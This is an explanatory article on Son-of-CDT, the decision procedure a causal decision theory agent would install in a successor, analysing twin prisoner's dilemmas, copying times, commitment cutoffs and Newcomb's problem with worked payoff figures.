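# Son-of-CDT: commitment as a repair for causal decision theory's failures to cooperate, and whether it supplies the reason to cooperate

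## Causal decision theory, commitment and the successor agent

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. It is the standard theory of rational choice in academic philosophy, and much of economics and statistics implicitly assumes it. Its best-known difficulty arises when an agent's choice reliably matches another agent's choice or prediction without causing it. CDT agents may then fail to cooperate even when cooperation would leave them all better off. An agent that foresees such a case can bind itself in advance to cooperate, or build a successor that will. Son-of-CDT is the decision procedure that a CDT agent would choose for this successor.

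### The prisoner's dilemma between twins

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. In the traditional story, two bank robbers in separate cells can each shorten their own sentence by betraying the other. The one-shot form has a single round, so neither player can reward or punish the other later. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses the payoffs below, where dollars stand for whatever the players value. Each entry lists the agent's payoff first.

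| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 / $1,000,000 | $0 / $1,001,000 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 / $0 | $1,000 / $1,000 |

In either column, the agent gets $1,000 more by defecting than by cooperating, so defection dominates cooperation. The other player can reason the same way. If both therefore defect, each gets $1,000 when each could have had $1,000,000.

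In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two players reason in exactly the same way, and both know it. They sit in separate rooms and neither choice affects the other, but they will choose alike because they reason alike. In this debate, "correlation" means a dependable match of this kind, which the choice does not cause. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a stricter version in which the players are identical deterministic programs, so one cannot cooperate while the other defects. Its payoffs are smaller (2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 for a lone defector against 0 for the cooperator), but the players rank the four outcomes in the same order.

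### Three readings of "if I did this"

The main theories agree on most of the procedure. The agent lists the possible outcomes, multiplies the utility of each by its probability if the agent were to do a given act, adds up the products, and picks the act with the highest total. The disagreement concerns the probability of an outcome *if I did this*. Write o for an outcome, U(o) for its utility, a for an act and x for what the agent has observed, with Σ for the sum over all outcomes. Then the agent chooses the act a that maximises:

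- in evidential decision theory (EDT), Σ U(o) · P(o | a, x)
- in causal decision theory (CDT), Σ U(o) · P(o | do(a), x)
- in logical decision theory (LDT), Σ U(o) · P(o | do(F(x) = a)), where F is the agent's own decision algorithm and F(x) is its output on the observation x

EDT is the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome. Its formula uses ordinary conditional probability, so the agent supposes that she has just learned of her own act and revises her other beliefs accordingly. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) point out in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* that one could estimate these probabilities by observing what similar agents do in the same situation and how they fare. In the twin case, an agent who learns that she has cooperated can infer that her twin has too. Cooperation is then worth $1,000,000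 and defection $1,000, so she cooperates. With these payoffs, cooperation has the higher expected value whenever the chance that the two choices agree exceeds 50.05 per cent.

CDT replaces conditioning with intervention, using the operator do(a) from Judea Pearl's work on causal models. To apply it, one sets the act to a, cuts the links between the act and its causes, recomputes whatever lies causally downstream, and leaves the rest of the world as it was. Observation alone would not be enough to estimate the result. MacDermott and colleagues compare the task to a randomised trial in which an outsider assigns acts to agents at random, in a way that no predictor could have foreseen. The twin's choice is not downstream of the agent's, so the probability p that the twin cooperates is the same whichever act the agent chooses. Cooperating is then worth $1,000,000 × p, and defecting is worth $1,000,000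 × p + $1,000, which is more whatever p is. The CDT agent therefore defects, and so does her twin. Many decision theorists accept this verdict because they hold that she cannot affect the other player's choice.

LDT is a family of theories on which an agent chooses as if she were fixing the output of her decision algorithm wherever anyone runs or predicts it. The best-known member is functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares set out in 2017. Like a CDT agent, an FDT agent intervenes on a model of the world, but she intervenes on the result of a computation rather than on a single bodily act. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the twins to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If we imagine one giving a different answer to 6288 + 1048, we should imagine the other doing so too, although no signal passes between them. If the algorithm outputs "cooperate", both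 twins cooperate and the agent receives $1,000,000; if it outputs "defect", both defect and she receives $1,000. The LDT agent therefore cooperates.

EDT and LDT agree about twins but disagree about some other correlations. The traditional example is an imaginary world in which smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer. Smoking would be evidence of the lesion, so on the usual analysis an EDT agent abstains. An LDT agent smokes, as a CDT agent does, because whether she has the lesion doesn't depend on the output of her decision algorithm. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the example badly confused and would retire it, but it shows which correlations LDT leaves out.

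LDT needs an account of how to discover what else would be different if an algorithm had a different output. None exists that is comparable to the well-developed account of how to learn causal structure from observation and experiment, and Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. The answer seems obvious for exact copies, but much less so for agents who merely resemble each other.

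LDT also differs in that the agent does not update on what she has seen before choosing an act, since x appears in the formula only inside F(x). In fuller versions of the theory, she chooses a policy that assigns an act to each situation she might meet, then does what it prescribes for the situation she is in. This will matter in cases where a benefit has already arrived by the time she has to act.

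### Kinds of commitment

A commitment is an action that fixes, or makes very likely, what the agent will do later. The simplest kind removes an option, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast before they passed the Sirens. A player in the twin dilemma could do the same by handing her move to a machine that can only cooperate.

A second kind leaves the option open but attaches a penalty to it. In the dilemma above, any fine of more than $1,000 for defecting makes cooperation the better act by CDT's own formula. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) describes a contract of this kind for Newcomb's problem, where a predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it expected the agent to leave a further $1,000 behind. The agent may pay $300,000 to sign the contract, and then owes $2,000 if she takes the extra $1,000, so taking it would leave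 her $1,000 worse off.

Both devices change the agent's circumstances but not how she decides. An agent with access to its own source code can instead rewrite its decision procedure, or write a new agent with the same goals and hand control to it. For most purposes these are equivalent, since CDT gives no special weight to whether a change happens inside the agent. The word "successor" covers both the modified agent and the newly built one.

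CDT agents have a use for such devices because they can foresee changes in their preferences about their own future acts. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, a draft on a website of explanatory articles, illustrates this with Newcomb's problem. Before the predictor arrives, a CDT agent might pay $100 for an assistant to stand by and threaten to shoot her if she takes the extra $1,000. Once the predictor has gone and the closed box is already full or empty, she would pay another $100 to send the assistant away. Her goals have not changed, and she has learned nothing unexpected. She is dynamically inconsistent, meaning that she now wants her future self to act in a way that she can foresee she will not want to act when the time comes.

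### Choosing a policy as an act

Installing a policy is itself something an agent does at a particular time, with effects that spread from that time onward, so CDT applies to it as it does to any other act. At time t, the agent considers each policy π that it could install and chooses the one that maximises

Σ U(o) · P(o | do(install π at t), x)

where x is now what the agent has observed by time t.

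Suppose someone is about to copy the agent and have it play a prisoner's dilemma against the copy. Any policy the agent installs now will also be copied, so installing a policy of cooperation causes both to cooperate. By causal reasoning, the agent expects $1,000,000 if it does this and $1,000 if it keeps using CDT. This calculation does not rely on evidence or logical connections, so a CDT agent can have a good causal reason to stop using CDT.

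Causal reasons of this sort support only some commitments. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine offering a CDT agent two binding commitments, one to leave the $1,000 behind in Newcomb's problem and one to abstain from smoking in the lesion case. She accepts the first if it takes effect before the predictor makes its prediction, because being bound will change the prediction. She rejects the second because it would not improve her chances of survival. This is some reason to expect the policy she would choose for a successor to resemble LDT more than EDT.

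Soares and Fallenstein state the general result that a CDT agent at time t should modify itself so that from then on it does what would have been best according to the causal picture at t. An ordinary CDT agent redraws that picture each time it acts and treats as fixed whatever it can no longer affect, which includes more as time passes. Its preferences over outcomes stay the same, but it evaluates each act from a later point in time, unless it installs a policy at t that keeps the point of evaluation there.

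A general decision procedure can cover dilemmas that the agent did not foresee when installing it. Specific commitments, such as contracts and hired gunmen, take foresight and money, and each covers only the case the agent arranged it for.

### Son-of-CDT

The term Son-of-CDT comes from discussions among logical decision theorists, many of them online, about what would become of an artificial agent that started out with CDT and could rewrite its own code. One blog post from these discussions, *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory*, proposes that any sufficiently powerful intelligence built to use CDT would soon modify itself to stop using it. Participants had described the procedure such an agent would adopt before they had a name for it, and Soares and Fallenstein analyse it without naming it. Arbital's introduction, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and others edited, gives "Son-of-CDT" as the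 logical decision theorists' name for the algorithm that CDT self-modifies to.

It also gives the now-standard description that Son-of-CDT follows LDT for correlations formed after the moment of commitment and CDT for correlations formed before it. In Arbital's example, the agent gains the power to rewrite itself at 7 a.m., and that moment is the cutoff. In Arbital's shorter page, *Son of CDT*, a CDT agent writes the code for a new agent, and the cutoff is the moment the code leaves its author. If the new agent builds further agents, they all inherit the original cutoff. The case of twins copied before or after the cutoff shows why the line is drawn there.

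Son-of-CDT is defined as whatever procedure a CDT agent would choose for its successor, which depends on what the agent expects the successor to encounter. An agent that expected a powerful being to reward agents for choosing the alphabetically first option would have a causal reason to install a successor that chooses alphabetically. The standard description of Son-of-CDT is a further claim. It holds, if at all, for an agent that expects others to respond to what its successor does or would do, but not to how it decides. Arbital's editors say they think the algorithm works out to this description in general, but they do not offer a proof.

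### Securing cooperation and justifying it

A commitment might secure cooperation for a CDT agent, so that the agents involved end up cooperating and collect the larger payoff. Whether it does depends on causal facts: when the agent could commit, what was already settled by then, and whether the other party's behaviour responds to the commitment. To commit, the agent may also have to pay a contract fee, for example, or give up an option that would later have been useful.

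A commitment might also justify cooperating, that is, supply the reason cooperation is the right choice. An agent can cooperate without such a reason. The player whose machine has only one button cooperates whatever she thinks of cooperation, and the player who faces a fine cooperates to avoid it. A successor built to cooperate does so because its designer stood to gain from building it that way, and that gain may be entirely in the past by the time the successor acts.

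According to Arbital, a defender of CDT thinks there are two subjects to study, rational choice and the procedure, irrational by CDT's standard, that a rational agent would force on its future self. A logical decision theorist thinks there is only one, because the right principle of choice is also the one an agent would want to keep following. Yudkowsky and Soares take the second view and argue that if it is rational to commit to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as though one had committed. They report that some causal decision theorists, including James Joyce, reject this inference and regard the resulting inconsistency over time as rational.

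## Twins copied before or after the commitment

Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that can change its own decision procedure at time t = 1. At t = 2 someone copies it. At t = 3 the original and the copy can each change their own procedure, and at t = 4 they play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma against each other. The agent's goals stay the same throughout. At t = 1 a CDT agent will rewrite itself to cooperate, but if it misses that opportunity, it will see no reason to do so at t = 3, which is why Son-of-CDT has a cutoff.

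### A copy that inherits the policy

At t = 1 there is only one agent, and the copy will inherit whatever policy that agent installs. A CDT agent that installs cooperation therefore causes itself to receive $1,000,000 rather than $1,000, and it would pay up to $999,000 for the chance to install cooperation before the copying.

These payoffs have a simple structure. A player gets $1,000,000 if the other player cooperates, plus $1,000 if she herself defects, and each entry in the table of payoffs is the sum of those two amounts. Installing cooperation therefore always costs $1,000. What it brings in depends on how much it raises the probability that the other player cooperates. Write Δ for that increase:

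Δ = P(copy cooperates | do(install "cooperate")) − P(copy cooperates | do(install "defect"))

For example, a CDT agent should install cooperation when Δ × $1,000,000 is more than $1,000, that is, when Δ is more than 0.001. If the copy is sure to inherit the policy, Δ is 1.

The copying need not be perfect. Suppose the copy inherits the policy with probability f and otherwise ends up with a policy that the agent cannot influence. Then Δ equals f, and installing cooperation increases the agent's expected payoff if f is greater than 0.001. Randomising does not help the agent. If each player independently cooperates with probability c, each expects $1,000 + $999,000 × c, which is highest when both always cooperate.

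The threshold is low because the sums are so unequal. With Soares and Fallenstein's smaller payoffs, where the other player's cooperation is worth 2 and one's own defection is worth 1, Δ would have to exceed one half.

An EDT agent can use the same inequality, but it measures the increase as 2m − 1, where m is the probability that the two choices match. Soares and Fallenstein consider it prudent to cooperate with an opponent whose choice is guaranteed to match one's own 90 per cent of the time. The increase is then 0.8, which is enough even with their payoffs. A CDT agent counts only the part of the increase that its own installation would cause.

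### A copy that already exists

By t = 3 the copy has its own code on its own machine, so anything the agent installs now will change only the agent's own play. Let q be the agent's credence that the copy will cooperate. Since q is the same whichever policy the agent picks, Δ is zero. With the dollar payoffs, installing "cooperate" is worth q × $1,000,000, and installing "defect" is worth $1,000 more, whatever q is. This is the same calculation CDT makes for a single act, because the policy affects only one player.

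MacDermott and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a different argument. They consider updateless CDT, a variant in which the agent, like an LDT agent, chooses a policy without first updating on what it has seen. This agent leaves the extra $1,000 behind in Newcomb's problem, even in a version where it can see that the other box is full. It still defects against its twin, because declining to update can matter only if the agent has observed something that bears on its choice, and in the twin dilemma each player makes a single choice without observing anything. They extend the point to the twin version of any game with that form.

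Their causal diagram also helps explain the cutoff. Shared source code sits at the top, with an arrow to each player's policy. On the physical reading, changing how the code compiles on one machine does not affect the other. An agent at t = 1 can change the source before the branches separate, but an agent at t = 3 can change only its own branch.

Nearly everyone would accept defection in one version of the t = 3 case. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a programmer who can change one player's code after the copying but before the game, and they agree with CDT that she should reprogram it to defect. Her edit breaks the correlation because nobody is making a matching change to the other player. When the players edit themselves, however, each edit is the output of the same procedure in the same circumstances. A CDT agent at t = 3 in effect evaluates its own edit as though an outside programmer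 were making it. Soares and Fallenstein object that it ignores the logical fact that if one copy modifies itself, so will the other.

### When both copies rewrite themselves at once

Arbital describes a selfish agent that is cloned at 6 a.m. At 7 a.m., the agent and its clone both gain the power to rewrite themselves, and both adopt the same new decision theory. The agent still wants its successor to defect against this clone, although it would want the successor to cooperate with a clone made after 7 a.m.

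The agent can predict that the clone will make the same change, and q already includes that prediction, because q is the agent's credence that the clone will cooperate at the end, after any rewriting. The two rewrites match because both depend on the code that the players shared at 6 a.m. When the agent evaluates a possible installation with the do operator, it cuts the link between that code and its own installation but leaves the link to the clone's installation in place. So only its own rewrite varies across the scenarios it compares.

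As the agent follows this reasoning, it will notice that it is about to install defection. It can infer that the clone is about to do the same and lower q to zero. Installing defection then yields $1,000, and installing cooperation yields nothing. Both players install defection, and their identical successors defect against each other and receive $1,000 each. The players were certain to match from the beginning, but neither could count that as a reason to cooperate.

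Logical decision theorists criticize the expectations that CDT agents form while deciding. Arbital uses Newcomb's problem to point out that such an agent can be badly wrong about what it will get from the act it chooses. In the twin case, an agent that starts with q at one half expects $501,000 from installing defection and then receives $1,000. One proposed patch has the agent note what it is inclined to do, revise its beliefs and recalculate. In some problems the recalculation never settles, but here it settles immediately, because the agent calculates that defection is better at every value of q. It then correctly expects $1,000. CDT and LDT agents still disagree about how much it would have received if it had installed cooperation. The CDT agent's answer is $0, and the LDT agent's is $1,000,000.

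A CDT agent would pay up to $999,000 at t = 1 to be bound to cooperate, but at t = 3 it would pay up to $1,000 to avoid being bound. Suppose that at t = 3 someone offers to bind each copy separately, and each pays $900 to refuse. Each copy ends up with $100, when each would have had $1,000,000 if both had accepted.

The successors can also treat identical opponents differently. Suppose someone clones the agent again at 8 a.m., after it has become Son-of-CDT. The players at noon are the agent, the 6 a.m. clone and the 8 a.m. clone, and all three run the same program. The agent cooperates with the later clone and defects against the earlier one, although the only relevant difference between them is how each came to run that program.

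### The cutoff as a causal boundary

Arbital's shorter page gives a more exact rule for the cutoff than clock time, which is convenient but can mislead. Under that rule, the successor acts as if it controls things that are both logically correlated with its acts and causally downstream of its creation. For twins, the question is whether the other player's policy is causally downstream of the installation.

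Two invented examples show that when a twin was created does not always determine whether the agent's commitment can affect it. In the first, a technician saves a backup of the agent at 6 a.m., the agent makes its commitment at 7 a.m., and the technician starts a copy from the backup at 8 a.m. The commitment did not affect the copy's code, so Son-of-CDT defects against it. In the second, a twin has existed since 6 a.m., but both players' machines will load a new program at 8 a.m. from a shared file that only the agent can edit. An edit at 7 a.m. will affect both players, so the agent has a causal reason to write "cooperate" in the file, even though the twin existed before the edit.

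Arbital's page says that the moment of creation has "magical significance" for a Son-of-CDT agent. This is because a CDT agent installing a conditional policy considers each kind of opponent separately. Cooperating has better causal effects against opponents whose code will descend from the installation, and defecting has better effects against all other twins. The best policy combines the two, which gives Son-of-CDT's rule for twins. Some people in the online discussions think that a CDT agent would choose a full LDT successor instead, but that dispute is mainly about predictors. Agents that build their successors independently, from different code, need some other causal link to cooperate, such as being able to read each other's programs.

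### Uncertainty about when the copying happens

An agent may have to commit without knowing whether it has already been copied. Suppose it will play one twin dilemma, and the copying happens after the commitment with probability r and before it with probability 1 − r. The table illustrates this case with the same dollar payoffs, where q is again the credence that an existing copy will cooperate.

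| Policy installed | Copying comes later | Copy already exists |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | $1,000,000 | q × $1,000,000 |
| Always defect | $1,000 | q × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |
| Cooperate only with a later copy | $1,000,000 | q × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |

Consider the first two policies, which do not require the successor to know when the copying happened. Compared with always defecting, always cooperating gains $999,000 if the copying comes later and loses $1,000 if it does not. Its expected advantage is

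r × $999,000 − (1 − r) × $1,000 = r × $1,000,000 − $1,000

This is positive when r exceeds 0.001. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the copying is still to come, an unconditional commitment to cooperate is worth $9,000 more than a commitment to defect. If the chance is 0.01 per cent, it is worth $900 less. The value of q makes no difference, because the commitment cannot influence a copy that already exists. With Soares and Fallenstein's payoffs, the commitment is worth making only when r exceeds one half, so an agent with modest gains from cooperation would have to be much more confident that the copying was still to come.

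Suppose that r is above the threshold but a copy already exists. The copy has the same evidence, so it is equally uncertain and also commits to cooperating. Both players then receive $1,000,000. Each committed only because the copying might not have happened yet, and believed that if it had, the commitment would waste $1,000. CDT agents who knew that the copy already existed would not have cooperated.

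If the successor will be able to tell when the copying happened, perhaps from a reliable date stamp, the agent can install the third policy, which does as well as the better of the other two in each column. This policy improves on always cooperating by (1 − r) × $1,000, so an agent with r at one half would pay up to $500 for the stamp. If the copy already exists, it will buy a stamp too. Both successors will then read that the copying came first, defect, and receive $1,000 each instead of the $1,000,000 each they would have received without the stamps. The agent buys the stamp for the same reason that it defects against an existing twin. It treats the twin's purchase as independent of its own, and on that assumption the information can only help.

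The evidence might also be inconclusive. If both players will see the same evidence, the best policy is to cooperate whenever that evidence leaves more than a 0.001 probability that the copying came after the commitment. A faded or ambiguous record would therefore be enough to make the successor cooperate.

### The cost of delay

In Newcomblike problems, other parties resemble or predict the agent. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that an agent that modifies itself at time t will score well in all such problems that begin after t but will continue to do poorly in those that began earlier. The later it commits, the more of these problems will have already begun.

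If someone copies an agent at 6 a.m., 8 a.m. and 10 a.m., and the agent later plays one twin dilemma against each copy, its total payoff depends on when it commits. If it commits at 7 a.m., it cooperates successfully with the two later copies and receives $2,001,000. If it commits at 9 a.m., it cooperates successfully with only the last copy and receives $1,002,000. If it commits at 11 a.m., it cooperates with none of them and receives $3,000. Each copy made before the commitment reduces the total by $999,000.

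A plan to commit later is not enough. An agent at t = 1 might intend to install cooperation at t = 3, but by then it would have a causal reason to drop the plan. Making the plan binding would itself be a commitment at t = 1. A CDT agent that expects to be copied therefore has good reason to commit at the first opportunity, unless the benefit of waiting outweighs missing the copies made in the meantime.

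The same example shows why later rewrites keep the original cutoff. Suppose the successor from 7 a.m. can rewrite itself again at 9 a.m. It still evaluates policies from the standpoint of 7 a.m., and from that standpoint it would lose by moving the cutoff forward, because it would then defect against the copy from 8 a.m. Moving the cutoff back would mean cooperating with the copy from 6 a.m., which it has never had a causal reason to do.

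The first opportunity to commit can also come too late, because someone may copy an agent before it has any power over its own code. A commenter on Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can you control the past* concludes from this that a CDT agent has no real way to fix itself. This is correct about copies made before the agent commits, because an agent that chooses every modification for its causal effects will never extend its cooperative policy to them. But it is too strong for later copies, since committing secures the full benefit of cooperating with them.

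### Selfish agents and distinguishable copies

In Arbital's example, the clone is selfish, and according to Arbital the agent should cooperate if the cloning came after 7 a.m. This assumes that any policy the agent installs will make both players act the same way. But a policy can assign different acts to different situations. If the original and the copy can tell which one they are, for instance because each sees a label on its screen, the agent can install a policy under which one cooperates and the other defects.

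There are then four possible policies, if one leaves aside randomisation. The figures below are an illustration based on the dollar payoffs.

| Policy | Original receives | Copy receives | Total | Expected payoff with even odds of being either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $2,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Original defects, copy cooperates | $1,001,000 | $0 | $1,001,000 | $500,500 |
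| Original cooperates, copy defects | $0 | $1,001,000 | $1,001,000 | $500,500 |
| Both defect | $1,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 |

An agent that cares only about the original will choose the second policy, which gives the original $1,000 more than mutual cooperation would, at the copy's expense. The agent can do this because the copying comes after the commitment, so it has full causal influence over both players. An LDT agent that cared only about the original and chose its policy before the copying would do the same. The standard description of Son-of-CDT as following LDT for later correlations therefore does not establish that twins will cooperate, because that also depends on whose payoffs the agent was trying to increase.

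Without labels, the second and third policies are unavailable, because the players see the same thing and so must act alike. Soares and Fallenstein explain how agents who care only about their own utility can cooperate in this situation. Both players understand that their payoffs must be equal, so they cooperate to get the higher of the two equal payoffs. With labels, the payoffs are no longer guaranteed to be equal.

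This effect occurs only if the agent cares almost exclusively about the original. If it cares equally about both players, it compares a total of $2,000,000 for mutual cooperation with $1,001,000 for exploitation. If it instead values each dollar for the copy as much as w dollars for the original, mutual cooperation is worth (1 + w) × $1,000,000, which exceeds $1,001,000 when w is above 0.001. The agent would therefore install cooperation for both even if it valued a dollar for the copy only as much as a cent for the original.

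A selfish agent might also give itself even odds of turning out to be the original or the copy. It would then expect $1,000,000 from mutual cooperation and $500,500 from exploitation. Here too a small chance is enough, since mutual cooperation has the higher expected payoff whenever the chance of being the copy is greater than 1 in 1,001.

The meaning of these odds is unclear when both players will exist and remember having been the agent. In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2017) approaches related problems by looking for the correct decision rather than the probability of being a particular individual. He finds that the decision depends on whether the agents are selfish or altruistic towards each other. The twin case can be analysed without settling what the odds mean. Every figure in the last column is half the corresponding total, so an agent that believes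 in even odds will rank the policies exactly as an agent that cares equally about both players.

Whether the copy needs a commitment also depends on its goal. If the agent's goal is "money for me", a perfect copy will have a goal in the same words, but "me" will refer to the copy. Under the exploitative policy the copy gets nothing, and it would defect if it could reconsider by CDT's standard, so the commitment must prevent it from reconsidering. If the goal is "money for the original", the copy needs no commitment. Its cooperation causes the original to receive $1,000,000, so an ordinary CDT copy will cooperate while an ordinary CDT original defects.

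The commitment is also unnecessary if each player cares equally about both players' payoffs. Suppose the copy already exists and each player wants to increase the total. By cooperating, a player gives up $1,000 and causes the other to receive $1,000,000, whatever the other does. Two CDT agents with this goal therefore cooperate at t = 3 without having installed the commitment. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma in dollars but not in the players' utilities. Whether the copy was made before or after the commitment matters when each player cares mainly about its own payoff. Carlsmith's essay *Can you control the past* stipulates this in its case of deterministic twins, where an AI system wants money only for itself and does not care about its copies.

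Uncertainty about identity can sometimes give an existing twin a causal reason to cooperate. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) start from the idea that an agent in Newcomb's problem should perhaps give some probability to being a simulation that the predictor is running to make its prediction. If it is the simulation, leaving the $1,000 behind might cause the predictor to fill the other box, so CDT itself could recommend leaving it. They investigate whether reasonable beliefs of this kind can make CDT recommend what the best policy adopted in advance would.

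In a similar case with twins, both players already exist, both care only about the original's money, and neither knows which of them is the original. If a player is the copy, cooperating gives the original an extra $1,000,000. If it is the original, defecting gives it an extra $1,000. At even odds, the expected gain is $500,000 from cooperating and $500 from defecting, so both CDT players cooperate. This result depends on their shared concern for the original. If each player instead wants money for itself, whether it is the original or the copy, it defects, because its choice still has no effect on what the other does.

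## A predictor that scanned the agent before or after the commitment

In Newcomb's problem, a player sees an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take only the closed box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). A reliable predictor has already studied her and put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected her to one-box, or nothing if it expected her to two-box. William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published the first analysis of it in 1969.

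The player's payoffs are the same as in the twin dilemma, with the predictor in the twin's place.

| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Player one-boxes | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Player two-boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

One-boxing corresponds to cooperating and two-boxing to defecting. The predictor has nothing at stake and no dilemma of its own, so two-boxing exploits nobody, and it doesn't matter whether the player cares about anyone else. The predictor also doesn't have to be a copy of the player or especially accurate. Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can you control the past* describes a version in which the player's great-grandfather, whose predictions were right about 80 per cent of the time, left the boxes in the family attic long ago.

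With an 80 per cent accurate predictor, an EDT agent values one-boxing at $800,000 and two-boxing at $201,000. A CDT agent values two-boxing at $1,000 more than one-boxing, however likely it thinks the closed box is to be full. Carlsmith illustrates the appeal of two-boxing with a friend who can see inside the closed box. Whatever the friend sees, she will say that the player would be richer taking both. In a 2009 survey of philosophers that Carlsmith cites, 31 per cent favoured two-boxing and 21 per cent one-boxing. In a 2020 survey, the figures were 39 and 31 per cent.

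### The time of the scan

Arbital applies the 7 a.m. cutoff to a predictor that predicts at 9 a.m. from an earlier scan of the agent's brain. The successor one-boxes if the scan took place at 8 a.m. and two-boxes if it took place at 6 a.m.

As with twins, installing a one-boxing policy is worthwhile if it raises the probability of the good outcome, here a full box, by more than 0.001. An 8 a.m. scan records whatever policy the agent installs at 7 a.m., so the installation affects the prediction. Installing one-boxing can be worthwhile even if the predictor is mediocre. Cooper and colleagues consider a predictor that fills the box with probability 0.75 for a one-boxer and 0.25 for a two-boxer. If it scans the agent after the commitment, a CDT agent expects $750,000 from installing one-boxing and $251,000 from installing two-boxing.

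Nothing the agent does at 7 a.m. can change a scan made at 6 a.m., so the agent values a two-boxing successor at $1,000 more than a one-boxing successor.

The predictor may know equally well in both cases what the successor will do. From the 6 a.m. scan, it can work out that the agent is about to gain the power to rewrite itself, what the agent will install, and how the result will choose. The predictor is right both times, but the agent receives $1,000,000 after the later scan and $1,000 after the earlier one. If the agent had been going to install one-boxing at 7 a.m., the predictor would have foreseen that too and filled the box. A CDT agent cannot count this as a reason to install one-boxing, because the installation would not have caused the predictor to fill the box.

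Whether a commitment helps therefore depends on when the predictor's data left the agent, which may be long before the prediction. Cooper and colleagues mention a predictor that works from the agent's DNA at birth. A CDT agent that considers the problem at any time after its birth will favour two-boxing, so no commitment it could make would help.

The philosopher Simon Burgess also divides the problem at the point where the predictor has all its information. He argues that the player should commit to one-boxing before that point, and that anyone who reaches the boxes without having committed should take both. He thinks the second piece of advice has little practical importance, because nearly all the money is already settled by then.

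### Paying for a restraint, then paying to remove it

CDT is dynamically inconsistent in Newcomb's problem as it is in the twin dilemma, and the sums involved are the same. If a perfect predictor will scan a CDT agent at 7:30 a.m., the agent would pay up to $999,000 at 7 a.m. to be bound to take only one box, and up to $1,000 at 8 a.m. to be released.

In Arbital's gunman example, an agent can pay twice, because the gunman costs $100 to hire and another $100 to dismiss. If the agent unexpectedly gets a chance to dismiss him, it does so, even if it believes that the predictor foresaw this and left the closed box empty. The amounts below assume these fees and a predictor that is always right.

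| What the agent does | Closed box | Net result |
|---|---|---|
| Hires nobody and two-boxes | Empty | $1,000 |
| Hires the gunman and one-boxes | Full | $999,900 |
| Hires the gunman, dismisses him and two-boxes | Empty | $800 |

An agent that pays for both services ends up $200 worse off than one that never tried to commit. The commitment must therefore also rule out accepting later offers of release.

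Arbital's editors compare this to a person who pays $1 to throw a switch and then $1 to throw it back, which behavioural economists consider irrational. New information can change what an agent wants to do. But on their view, an agent with constant goals should not be able to predict that its preferences will reverse, just as a good reasoner should not be able to predict which way evidence will move her beliefs.

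In a blog post, *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz defends a mismatch between planning and acting. He is responding to Newcomb Insurance, a case from Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. The open box is empty, and the closed box contains $100 if the predictor expected one-boxing. After choosing, but before seeing inside the closed box, the player must bet on whether the prediction was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

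| Sequence of choices | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One-box, bet it was right | $125 | −$75 |
| One-box, bet it was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Two-box, bet it was right | $25 | $25 |
| Two-box, bet it was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

When a CDT player comes to bet, she trusts the predictor and bets that it was right. Yet each sequence that ends with this bet pays less in both columns than another sequence. One-boxing and betting on accuracy pays less than two-boxing and betting on an error, and two-boxing and betting on accuracy pays less than one-boxing and betting on an error. Causalists defend two-boxing by arguing that one should not choose an act that one knows to be worse than some identifiable alternative. Ahmed argues that the same principle should apply to sequences of choices, and that CDT violates it there.

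Schwarz replies that a player controls only the choice in front of her and should treat her later choices like another person's. Two defectors in a prisoner's dilemma would both have done better if both had cooperated, but neither could have brought that about alone. The planning perspective wrongly treats a player's later acts as under her present control. This explains how the agent with the gunman could coherently reverse itself, since it can affect the scan at 7 a.m. but not at 8 a.m.

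Newcomb Insurance also shows that being able to choose a whole sequence at once is not always profitable. On Schwarz's analysis, a CDT player who could do so would be stuck, undecided between the two sequences that bet on an error. If the predictor cannot foresee how she will resolve her indecision, she can expect $75. For a player who makes the choices one at a time, Schwarz's preferred version of CDT recommends settling on one-boxing and betting that the prediction was right, with an expected payoff of $125.

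### Rachel and Irene

One-boxers ask why two-boxers are not rich if they are so rational. James Joyce answers in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999) with a dialogue that Arbital quotes at length. In it, a psychologist has put $1,000,000 in the bank account of anyone he expected to refuse an offer of $1,000. Irene, who refuses the $1,000, is rich, and Rachel, a causal decision theorist who takes it, is not.

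Rachel says she knew she was not the type the psychologist expected to refuse the $1,000, so it was the most she could get, whatever she did. Irene asks whether Rachel wishes she were more like her. Rachel admits that she does, but denies that this makes refusing rational. In Joyce's words, she is "wishing for Irene's options, not sanctioning her choice". Carlsmith illustrates the causalist's point with the amounts at stake. Two-boxers nearly always choose between nothing and $1,000 and take the $1,000, while one-boxers nearly always choose between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000 and take the smaller amount. On the causalist's view, the predictor gave one-boxers better options because of the type of person they are, but they still chose wrongly among them.

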